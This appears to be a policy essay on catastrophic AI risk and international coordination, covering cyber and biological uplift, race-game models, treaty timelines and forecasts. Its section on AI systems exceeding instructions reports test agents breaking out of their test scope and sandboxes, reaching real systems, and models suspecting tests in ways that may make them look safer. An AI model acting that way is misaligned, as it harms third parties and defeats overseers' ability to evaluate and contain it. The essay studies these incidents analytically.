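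The effect is much larger on written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use the models well or when to trust them.

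The two studies are easy to reconcile. Someone can read an excellent explanation of how to play the violin and still be unable to play it. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and a beginner may not know which details to describe to the AI.

Experts already have those skills, so AI may help them more. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, asked virologists difficult practical questions matched to their specialities. The virologists answered about 22% correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the test. But making a working weapon takes much more than answering questions, and a test score doesn't show how much AI would improve an expert's work.

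All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. If biological ability has risen as quickly as hacking ability did between April and November 2026, the reassuring laboratory trial is badly out of date. Novices will probably take longer to succeed in biology than in hacking, because laboratory work requires physical skill while software can run thousands of attempts in a night, but nobody can estimate how much longer from a trial of older models. The safeguards that AI companies added in 2025 were precautions and are not evidence that a novice had succeeded.

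### AI systems that exceed their instructions

In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, one of several such incidents that summer. According to Martin's September report, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. An agent at Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, also left its test environment.

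Similar incidents also happened in the British government's tests. On July 25, AISI began a routine evaluation in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. The instructions listed the systems in scope and named several that were off limits. AISI later notified the companies of 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test's scope. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. AISI had given the agents live internet access and disabled some of the safeguards to measure their underlying ability.

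These agents had orders to hack and went further than they were allowed to. That is different from an AI forming a hostile plan of its own, and it has more ordinary explanations. An agent might lose track of a restriction during a long task, or training might have rewarded it more for reaching the goal than for keeping to the rules. The explanation makes little difference to the owner of a system that the agent breaks into, but it matters a great deal for prediction, because developers can probably fix forgetfulness more easily than they can fix a system that understands a rule and works around it.

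Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) quotes security specialists who said that agents straying beyond their test environments was nothing new. They were surprised that AI companies lacked the internal controls to see it happening. It is reassuring that specialists find the behaviour familiar, but the companies' lack of controls is rather alarming. The specialists' comments also support an ordinary remedy, better containment and monitoring, which would not require solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.

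Newer models seem to behave better, but they can still break rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding describes independent tests in which Astra exceeded its scope.

Anthropic reported a larger improvement. In November 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

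Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility in 96% of cases in a separate British test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose the model had suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's scenarios too, and had behaved perfectly in all of them. The overall rate of 3.1% would then come entirely from the other 4% of scenarios, and the model would have broken the rules in about 78% of those. If suspicion instead makes no difference to its behaviour, 3.1% is a fair estimate for similar situations in real use. We can't tell from the figure alone which is closer to the truth. A model that thinks it is in a test might even break the rules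 more often, because it expects no real harm to follow.

The improvement from 39% to 3.1% is therefore welcome but ambiguous. The model could be respecting boundaries more, recognising tests more often, or both. Researchers could learn more by comparing behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

These incidents show that capable agents sometimes cross explicit limits and affect outsiders, and that their developers don't always notice in time. None of them meets the strict definition of loss of control, because the people responsible could stop the agents once they noticed. The claim that an AI could become impossible to stop requires further assumptions, for instance that it could hide, obtain its own computing power and resist attempts to shut it down.

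### AI targeting in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026 provided the most direct evidence of AI's role in a conflict between states. The US military used Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help identify and select targets. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

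That is one target every 86 seconds, which suggests why critics worry about human supervision. If AI produces targets faster than a staff can check them, commanders must either leave some targets unstruck or check less carefully. Officers may have had more than 86 seconds to consider each target, since many people can work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war.

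One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. By November 26 the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

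The dispute is partly about what would count as AI being at fault. If the intelligence was out of date, human planners using it might also have chosen the school. In 1999, without modern AI, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a mistake the United States blamed partly on outdated maps. But software that processed its data correctly could still have contributed to the deaths in Minab if it led officers to trust the data too much or left them too little time to question it. An investigation would have to establish what Maven recommended, what the officers saw, and how long they spent reviewing it.

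The role of individual AI models is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If Anthropic's CEO doesn't know whether or how the military used Claude in the strike, outside experts are unlikely to know either.

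The war shows that AI can speed up an attack once leaders have decided to fight. It provides no example of AI starting a war or of two automated forces drawing each other into one. The case for those dangers rests on reasoning about speed and error, and on older cases in which people misread an accident as an attack.

### How strong the evidence is

| Threat | Observed harm | Demonstrated capability | Inference |
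|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | More AI-assisted attacks, with unknown total damage | Breaking through a hardened simulated network; finding weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Crippling attacks on well-defended infrastructure |
| Biological weapons | None in these studies | Strong answers to written problems; no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory | AI enabling someone to make and use a weapon they otherwise couldn't |
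| Loss of control | Small intrusions that people contained | Crossing explicit limits in tests | An AI that people can't stop |
| Conflict between states | Deaths in Minab, with AI's contribution in dispute | Helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day | AI starting a war or causing one to escalate |

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, where both test results and real attacks suggest the threat is serious. It is weakest for biological weapons, at least for novices, because the best experiment found no clear effect. The evidence for loss of control is in between, because there are many real examples, but all are minor.

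Almost none of the observed harm comes near the thresholds for a catastrophe. The possible exception is the Minab strike, which exceeded the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths for a major harm event. Whether it should count depends on what AI contributed, which is unresolved. Premise 1 rests on inference for harm on the scale of a million deaths, and experts' forecasts differ widely on how likely such harm is.

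Even so, the timing of the cyber evidence should make people cautious about taking reassurance from a lack of observed harm. In April, AISI saw a model complete an attack on its small, weakly defended test network, and in November, British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Those attacks were unsophisticated and didn't use the most capable models. But anyone who had waited for them before taking the test results seriously would have had seven months less to prepare.

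## Why action by single countries and companies may not be enough

Supporters of premise 2, that governments and companies acting alone would leave much of the risk in place, argue that whoever slows down alone falls behind rivals, that the total risk depends heavily on the least careful developers, and that dangerous capabilities spread across borders despite national rules.

### The race

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to slow down AI development or race ahead. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first.

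| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side is reckless or badly informed.

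Suppose they agree to slow down, and a cheat who is caught loses F. If inspectors catch cheats with probability d, cheating is worth 4 − dF on average, so keeping the agreement is the better choice when dF is greater than 1. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 10 if they catch only one in ten, which is more than any other payoff in the game.

Nobody can fine a superpower for cheating, but its rival can respond by racing too. Suppose the payoffs arrive every month for a year, and A cheats from the start. A gets 4 a month until B finds out and responds, and 1 a month after that. If B takes three months, A ends up with 21, compared with 36 for a year of cooperation. A gains by cheating from the start only if B takes more than eight months to respond. This assumes that neither side knows when the competition will end, since otherwise A could wait and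 cheat in the last few months. It also assumes that a short lead isn't decisive. If three months of secret progress were enough to win permanently, the threat to resume racing wouldn't deter A from cheating.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how this window might change during a pause in AI development. Countries keep adding chips while they pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind the paused leader needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, but less than six months if it cheats after two years. Monitoring strict enough to deter cheating is worth its cost for about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The scenario is invented, but it shows why an agreement that works in its first year could fail in its third.

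Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely do better in each round than two who both play safe, but they accumulate a risk of disaster. Two safe players can expect 59 points over the whole game, while two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better by playing safe only if the risk exceeds about 13%. A government that faced these payoffs and put the risk at 5% would see no dilemma, so disagreement about premise 1 leads to disagreement about premise 2.

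A large enough danger might make an agreement unnecessary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would both lose all their future profits in a disaster. They race when the risk is low, but each slows down out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, and an agreement could move the companies from racing to slowing down. But these companies count only their own lost profits, so a risk too low to slow them down could still be far too high for everybody else. Restraint is also harder to sustain if the companies can hide their progress from each other.

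### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Lawfare notes.

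A company would behave that way if it sincerely preferred for everyone to slow down but wouldn't do so alone, or if it wanted a respectable excuse to race. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, takes the second view. It accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about AI that improves itself while advertising it to investors as a competitive advantage. The game can't show which view is right, because sincere and insincere companies both race until they have an agreement. Offering Anthropic a verifiable agreement would be a better test.

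Investors add to the pressure. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. AI stocks fell in the week after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its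 model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Postponing a training run by six weeks can delay progress by only a few days because the company's other research continues. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks, since it doesn't cover a company halting all its research.

Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, may do more. Lifland estimates that keeping up this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence,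 AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates a 14-day or 60-day wait would cause a delay well short of a year.

Companies could try to escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down, but that may be illegal. On September 12, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies six days later. The subscribers argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said companies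 need not wait for one.

The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. Congress could therefore remove this obstacle without consulting any other country, although President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. The lawsuit supports the case for national legislation but does little to show that a global plan is needed.

### The least careful developer

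Even if developers weren't competing, one of many acting alone could reduce the total risk only slightly. Suppose each of ten developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. If one developer halves its own risk, that chance falls only to about 17.5%. If it closes down, the other nine still have a 16.6% chance of causing a disaster between them. If all ten halve their risk, the chance falls to 9.6%.

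This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, so that a disaster at one developer does not make a disaster at another more likely. But real developers use similar methods, and a flaw in a shared technique could affect all of them. In the extreme case, either all ten fail or none does, and the chance of at least one disaster is 2% rather than 18%. Acting alone is no more useful in this case, because if one developer fixed the flaw, the other nine would still have it and the chance would still be 2%.

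The calculation also gives every developer the same risk. If nine instead have a 1% risk and one has a 10% risk, the combined risk is 17.8%. Eliminating one careful developer's risk lowers this to 17.0%, while halving the reckless developer's risk lowers it to 13.2%. An agreement among careful developers may therefore achieve little, and the reckless one is probably the hardest to recruit.

However, a single company can change what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says rivals then become much more interested in those practices. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps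 for the whole industry.

This kind of influence can be valuable. If one of the ten equally risky developers published a technique that cut each developer's risk by a tenth, the combined risk would fall to 16.6%, the same as if that developer had closed down. But rivals will copy a cheap practice, such as hosting an evaluator, more readily than an expensive one, such as postponing a product by a year.

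### How capabilities spread

A national government can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Thieves can copy the weights (trained parameters) of a closed model and run it without the developer's safeguards. Customers can resell access to people the developer would have refused.

A single company can do most about theft, and one of Anthropic's two main reasons for delaying its training run was to protect its model weights better. Resale is harder to stop. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 the company had barred companies majority-owned from restricted regions such as China from using its services, wherever those companies are based. Such a rule stops customers who are honest about who they are or bad at hiding it. The attackers British officials described in November 2026 were still using illegally resold access.

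Ideas spread as well. In Gan's scenario, the country in second place initially gets 81% of its progress from methods that the leader developed. This figure follows from his assumptions about how quickly the follower could catch up, and nobody has measured it. The spread of ideas also helps the case for acting alone, because a leader that stops advancing stops supplying its rivals with new ideas. This is why a six-month lead takes 12 months to disappear in his model.

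On June 12, 2026, the US government tested how far its power over AI extends by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department had acted under a 2018 export-control law. The law firm Mayer Brown called the extension of such controls to AI models unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

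In a single evening, one government had cut off a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is less clear whether this removed a dangerous capability. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, attackers could still find those flaws by using another model.

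The US government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the US power to restrict models a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. If other countries respond by building their own models, repeated use of that power would weaken it.

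### Could a few countries be enough?

A few countries and companies control the supply of advanced chips. Chhabra called access to chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. Anthropic would benefit from a weaker Chinese industry, but training a frontier model without a great many chips is hard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. Such an agreement would need far fewer members than a climate treaty.

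This is a good objection to the idea that nothing can happen until every country signs, but it doesn't show that one country is enough, because in the race game both rivals have to slow down. How much one country can do alone depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a year of extra research would make advanced AI safe, the United States might be able to pause its whole industry for that long without losing its lead. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, in which case the United States would need China's agreement. Nobody knows who is right, because researchers haven't yet worked out how to make advanced AI safe.

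AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that national rules can still be a sensible first step, but their design matters. In Gan's scenario, a monthly limit on risk makes the leading country's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. The limit slows the leader mainly at the end, when AI systems are very capable and a rival that is still racing can catch up.

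Another objection is that defence is mostly local. A hospital can install security updates, replace weak passwords and back up its records without China's cooperation, and British officials said that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks they had seen. This objection is largely right about ordinary cybercrime, but it is weaker for threats that local defences can't keep out, such as a new pathogen.

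The most serious objection is that a leading country may be safer staying ahead than joining an agreement. Amodei says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a government that slows down while its rival cheats could be dominated by that rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains that governments give this danger so much weight because defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while losing control of AI is a later one. But a lead does not protect a country that loses control of its own AI, and the shorter the lead, the less time there is to test each model.

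Leading in AI may also be compatible with reaching an agreement. Gan calculates that if the second-place country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A leader that wants an agreement should therefore seek one while it still has a clear lead. Its rival may be reluctant to accept an agreement that keeps it behind, though Gan assumes that both sides gain enough from lower risk to make an agreement worthwhile.

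### Which threats need joint action

Defending against ordinary cyberattacks requires the least international cooperation. Countries gain by sharing warnings and pursuing criminals together, but each can greatly improve its own defences alone. Weaknesses in cryptography are similar, because every organisation has to replace its own vulnerable software.

Protecting against biological weapons requires wider cooperation. A single careless developer or open-weight model could help an attacker anywhere, and an infectious disease could spread far beyond the country attacked. Governments can still control laboratories and prepare medical supplies on their own territory.

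Whether a single company or country can deal with loss of control depends on the scale of the problem. A company can contain an agent that strays from a test, as several did in 2026. It can't stop a race to automate AI research on its own. Slowing that race would require agreement only among the few countries able to build frontier models, at least until the necessary methods and chips become common, but those countries would have to accept much stricter limits than an agreement to share warnings would require.

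Preventing conflict between states requires action by the rivals themselves. The United States can insist that its officers approve every strike, but it can't alone prevent a Chinese commander from mistaking an accident for an attack. For that it needs a way to talk to Beijing, which the two governments can set up without involving other countries.

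## Whether the world can wait for clearer evidence

Two governments can set up a hotline within months, but it would take them much longer to set up inspections that can check what a rival's AI laboratories are doing. Premise 3, that states can't count on enough warning, depends on how much longer.

Waiting is safe only if states can build the arrangements within the period of useful warning, which runs from when governments accept the evidence to when the harm occurs. The months they spend arguing about the evidence don't count. If building takes B years and the useful warning lasts W years, and B is greater than W, work has to start B − W years before governments accept the evidence.

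Suppose an inspection system takes five years to build, and clear evidence of a coming disaster arrives only one year ahead. If the disaster is due in 2034, states that wait for the evidence will start building in 2033 and finish in 2038. To be ready in time, they would have to start by 2029, four years before the evidence arrives.

This is a little too strict, because a half-built inspectorate is better than none and governments work faster in an emergency. But they would have to work five times as fast to build in one year an inspectorate that would normally take five.

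### How long treaties take

A treaty gives limited protection if nobody can check compliance, so estimates of how long one takes to build should run from the first serious warning to the first working checks.

| Arrangement | First serious warning | Signed | First working checks | Years from warning to checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945 | 1968 | 1972 | 27 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1974 | 1987 | 1990 | 16 |
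| Rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Not yet | None | 13 so far |

Scientists on the American atomic bomb project warned their government of a nuclear arms race in June 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb. The United States proposed international control the following year, and the Soviet Union refused. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the first inspection agreement under it, with Finland, took effect in 1972. Even then, inspectors mostly checked the material that states declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. A stronger model agreement, designed to help inspectors find undeclared activity, followed in 1997, 52 years after the scientists' warning.

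The Montreal Protocol was quicker. Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and states signed the protocol in 1987. In 1990 they adopted a procedure for dealing with members that broke it. The protocol has no international inspectors. Members report their own figures, and scientists can check them by measuring the air. That is how they noticed in 2018 that someone was producing a banned gas again. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, although it needs a lot of chips and electricity.

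Of the three, the talks on autonomous weapons are the closest to AI in subject and the least encouraging. A UN human rights expert called for a moratorium on such weapons in 2013. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Their experts have two years to write a text, and it is still undecided whether it will be binding.

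Three cases are too few to establish a normal building time. The two finished treaties are successes, which makes the record look better than it is. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, was signed in 1972 and still has no inspectors. But much of the delay came from a lack of urgency rather than from the work itself. Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took only about nine months, and after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had a working hotline by the end of August 1963. Building time therefore ranges from under a year for a communication link to decades for intrusive inspection, so premise 3 may hold for only some parts of a plan.

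### How much time forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability give a rough idea of how long the world has to prepare. Dangerous misuse could come earlier, with weaker models, or serious harm could come years later or never.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports a new date from Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes. The longest timelines come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

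| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date | Spread or revision | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method | Extrapolated trends and a simulation |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Previously 2031 | Forecasters' judgement |
| LEAP experts | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2050 | 25% chance by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Survey |
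| LEAP superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | | Survey |

The LEAP dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The AI Futures Project's date applies only if nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

Definitions explain part of the gap. LEAP's AGI has to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. The AI Futures Project's automated researcher could be running inside one company before the public had heard of it. The framing of a question can also move survey answers by ten to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mainly by language models under human direction. The LEAP experts also answered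 six months before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast.

That evidence came from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI still accounted for 80% of that smaller speed-up, AI alone would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

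The AI Futures Project used half a dozen methods that broadly agree, but most of them rely on data about Anthropic, so if those data are misleading, several methods will be wrong for the same reason. Outsiders can't check the data properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

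The Bletchley summit of November 2023, where governments jointly warned of catastrophic harm, is a reasonable starting point for timing how long AI checks would take to build. Working checks would begin in 2039 at the Montreal Protocol's pace and in 2050 at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. These happen to be the lower-quartile and median dates for AGI from LEAP's experts. So even the slower forecasts leave little or no time to spare, and someone who expects AGI in 2050 still has good reason to want work on inspection to start now.

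If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the fastest forecasts predict, an inspection treaty on any historical schedule will come too late even if states start tomorrow. Sarma and colleagues call the possibility of AGI within one to four years "an argument for urgency". That is right for hotlines, emergency plans and better security at AI companies, but for a treaty that needs sixteen years it is closer to a reason to give up. The case for starting slow work such as a treaty now is strongest if dangerous AI is one or two decades away, or if states use quicker measures to delay it.

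### Why the warning could shrink

Warning signs give governments less time to respond when AI progress speeds up. Suppose a model is two years of ordinary progress away from being able to do something catastrophic. Governments would have one year if progress became twice as fast and about ten weeks if it became ten times as fast, but diplomatic negotiations would still take as long as usual.

Automated AI research could cause such an acceleration because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, which would then help build better AI systems.

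In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this speed-up. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. AI capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers discover. If only the discoveries speed up, they must come perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Making discoveries takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and doubling or tripling that pace takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

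The same square root also limits acceleration, because with the computing power for experiments held constant, ten times the labour produces only about 3.2 times the discoveries. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists this shortage of computing power among four things that could prevent a runaway acceleration. The others are tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns, and training runs that take a long time however clever the researchers are. Even if people had to do only 10% of the work at the old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that finding doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

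Governments could also slow the process deliberately. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic has asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to build their successors. That would give regulators enough notice of each new generation to test a model or call an emergency meeting.

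People can also disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These are well-informed people judging one company by its own written rules. Thirty governments with less access would probably take longer to agree, and every month they spent arguing would leave less time to act on the warning.

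Some indicators can change sharply between international meetings. GovAI reports that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. An international committee that met once a year could have seen nothing notable at one meeting and learned of the whole increase only at the next.

### The case for waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late, which arises because AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. The report's first edition described a partial solution, using measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears or that require developers to show a model is safe before releasing it. Such triggers are a good way to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but they don't shorten the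 time needed to build the capacity to enforce them. For example, a rule that calls for inspections when AI reaches some milestone only works if there are already inspectors to carry them out.

Governments that wait for clearer evidence also assume that it will come. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automated research are getting harder to measure. Governments might wait several years and know less about the newest models than they do now.

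Skeptics can reasonably point to a long record of failed predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August and marked four as misses, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so this isn't a fair sample of forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected slower progress.

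The AI Futures Project's own dates have moved both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo once moved his date for autonomous AI research back to the early 2030s, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his date for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November he and his colleagues settled on 2027 for the harder milestone of automated research. I wouldn't stake a plan on any of these dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, which has a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. At that rate the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. An error of up to two years makes little difference to a treaty that takes sixteen years.

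The worry that early rules will lock in mistakes is stronger. Many forecasters measured AI by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding. A treaty that had used a time horizon as its trigger would now depend on a measure that some of its keenest users distrust.

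An early mistake does less damage if states can correct it easily. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967, and this has proved practically impossible to change. The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying gases, which was far too little, but it let members tighten the limits as the science improved, and within three years they had agreed to a complete phase-out. States worried about bad early rules should therefore follow Montreal's example and make the limits easy to change, rather than wait for perfect limits and delay the institution as well.

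Smaller disasters may come first and frighten governments into acting, as the Chernobyl nuclear accident did in April 1986. By the end of that October, a convention requiring states to report such accidents quickly was in force. But the IAEA was already 29 years old and had staff who could help draft the convention. A broader convention on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994.

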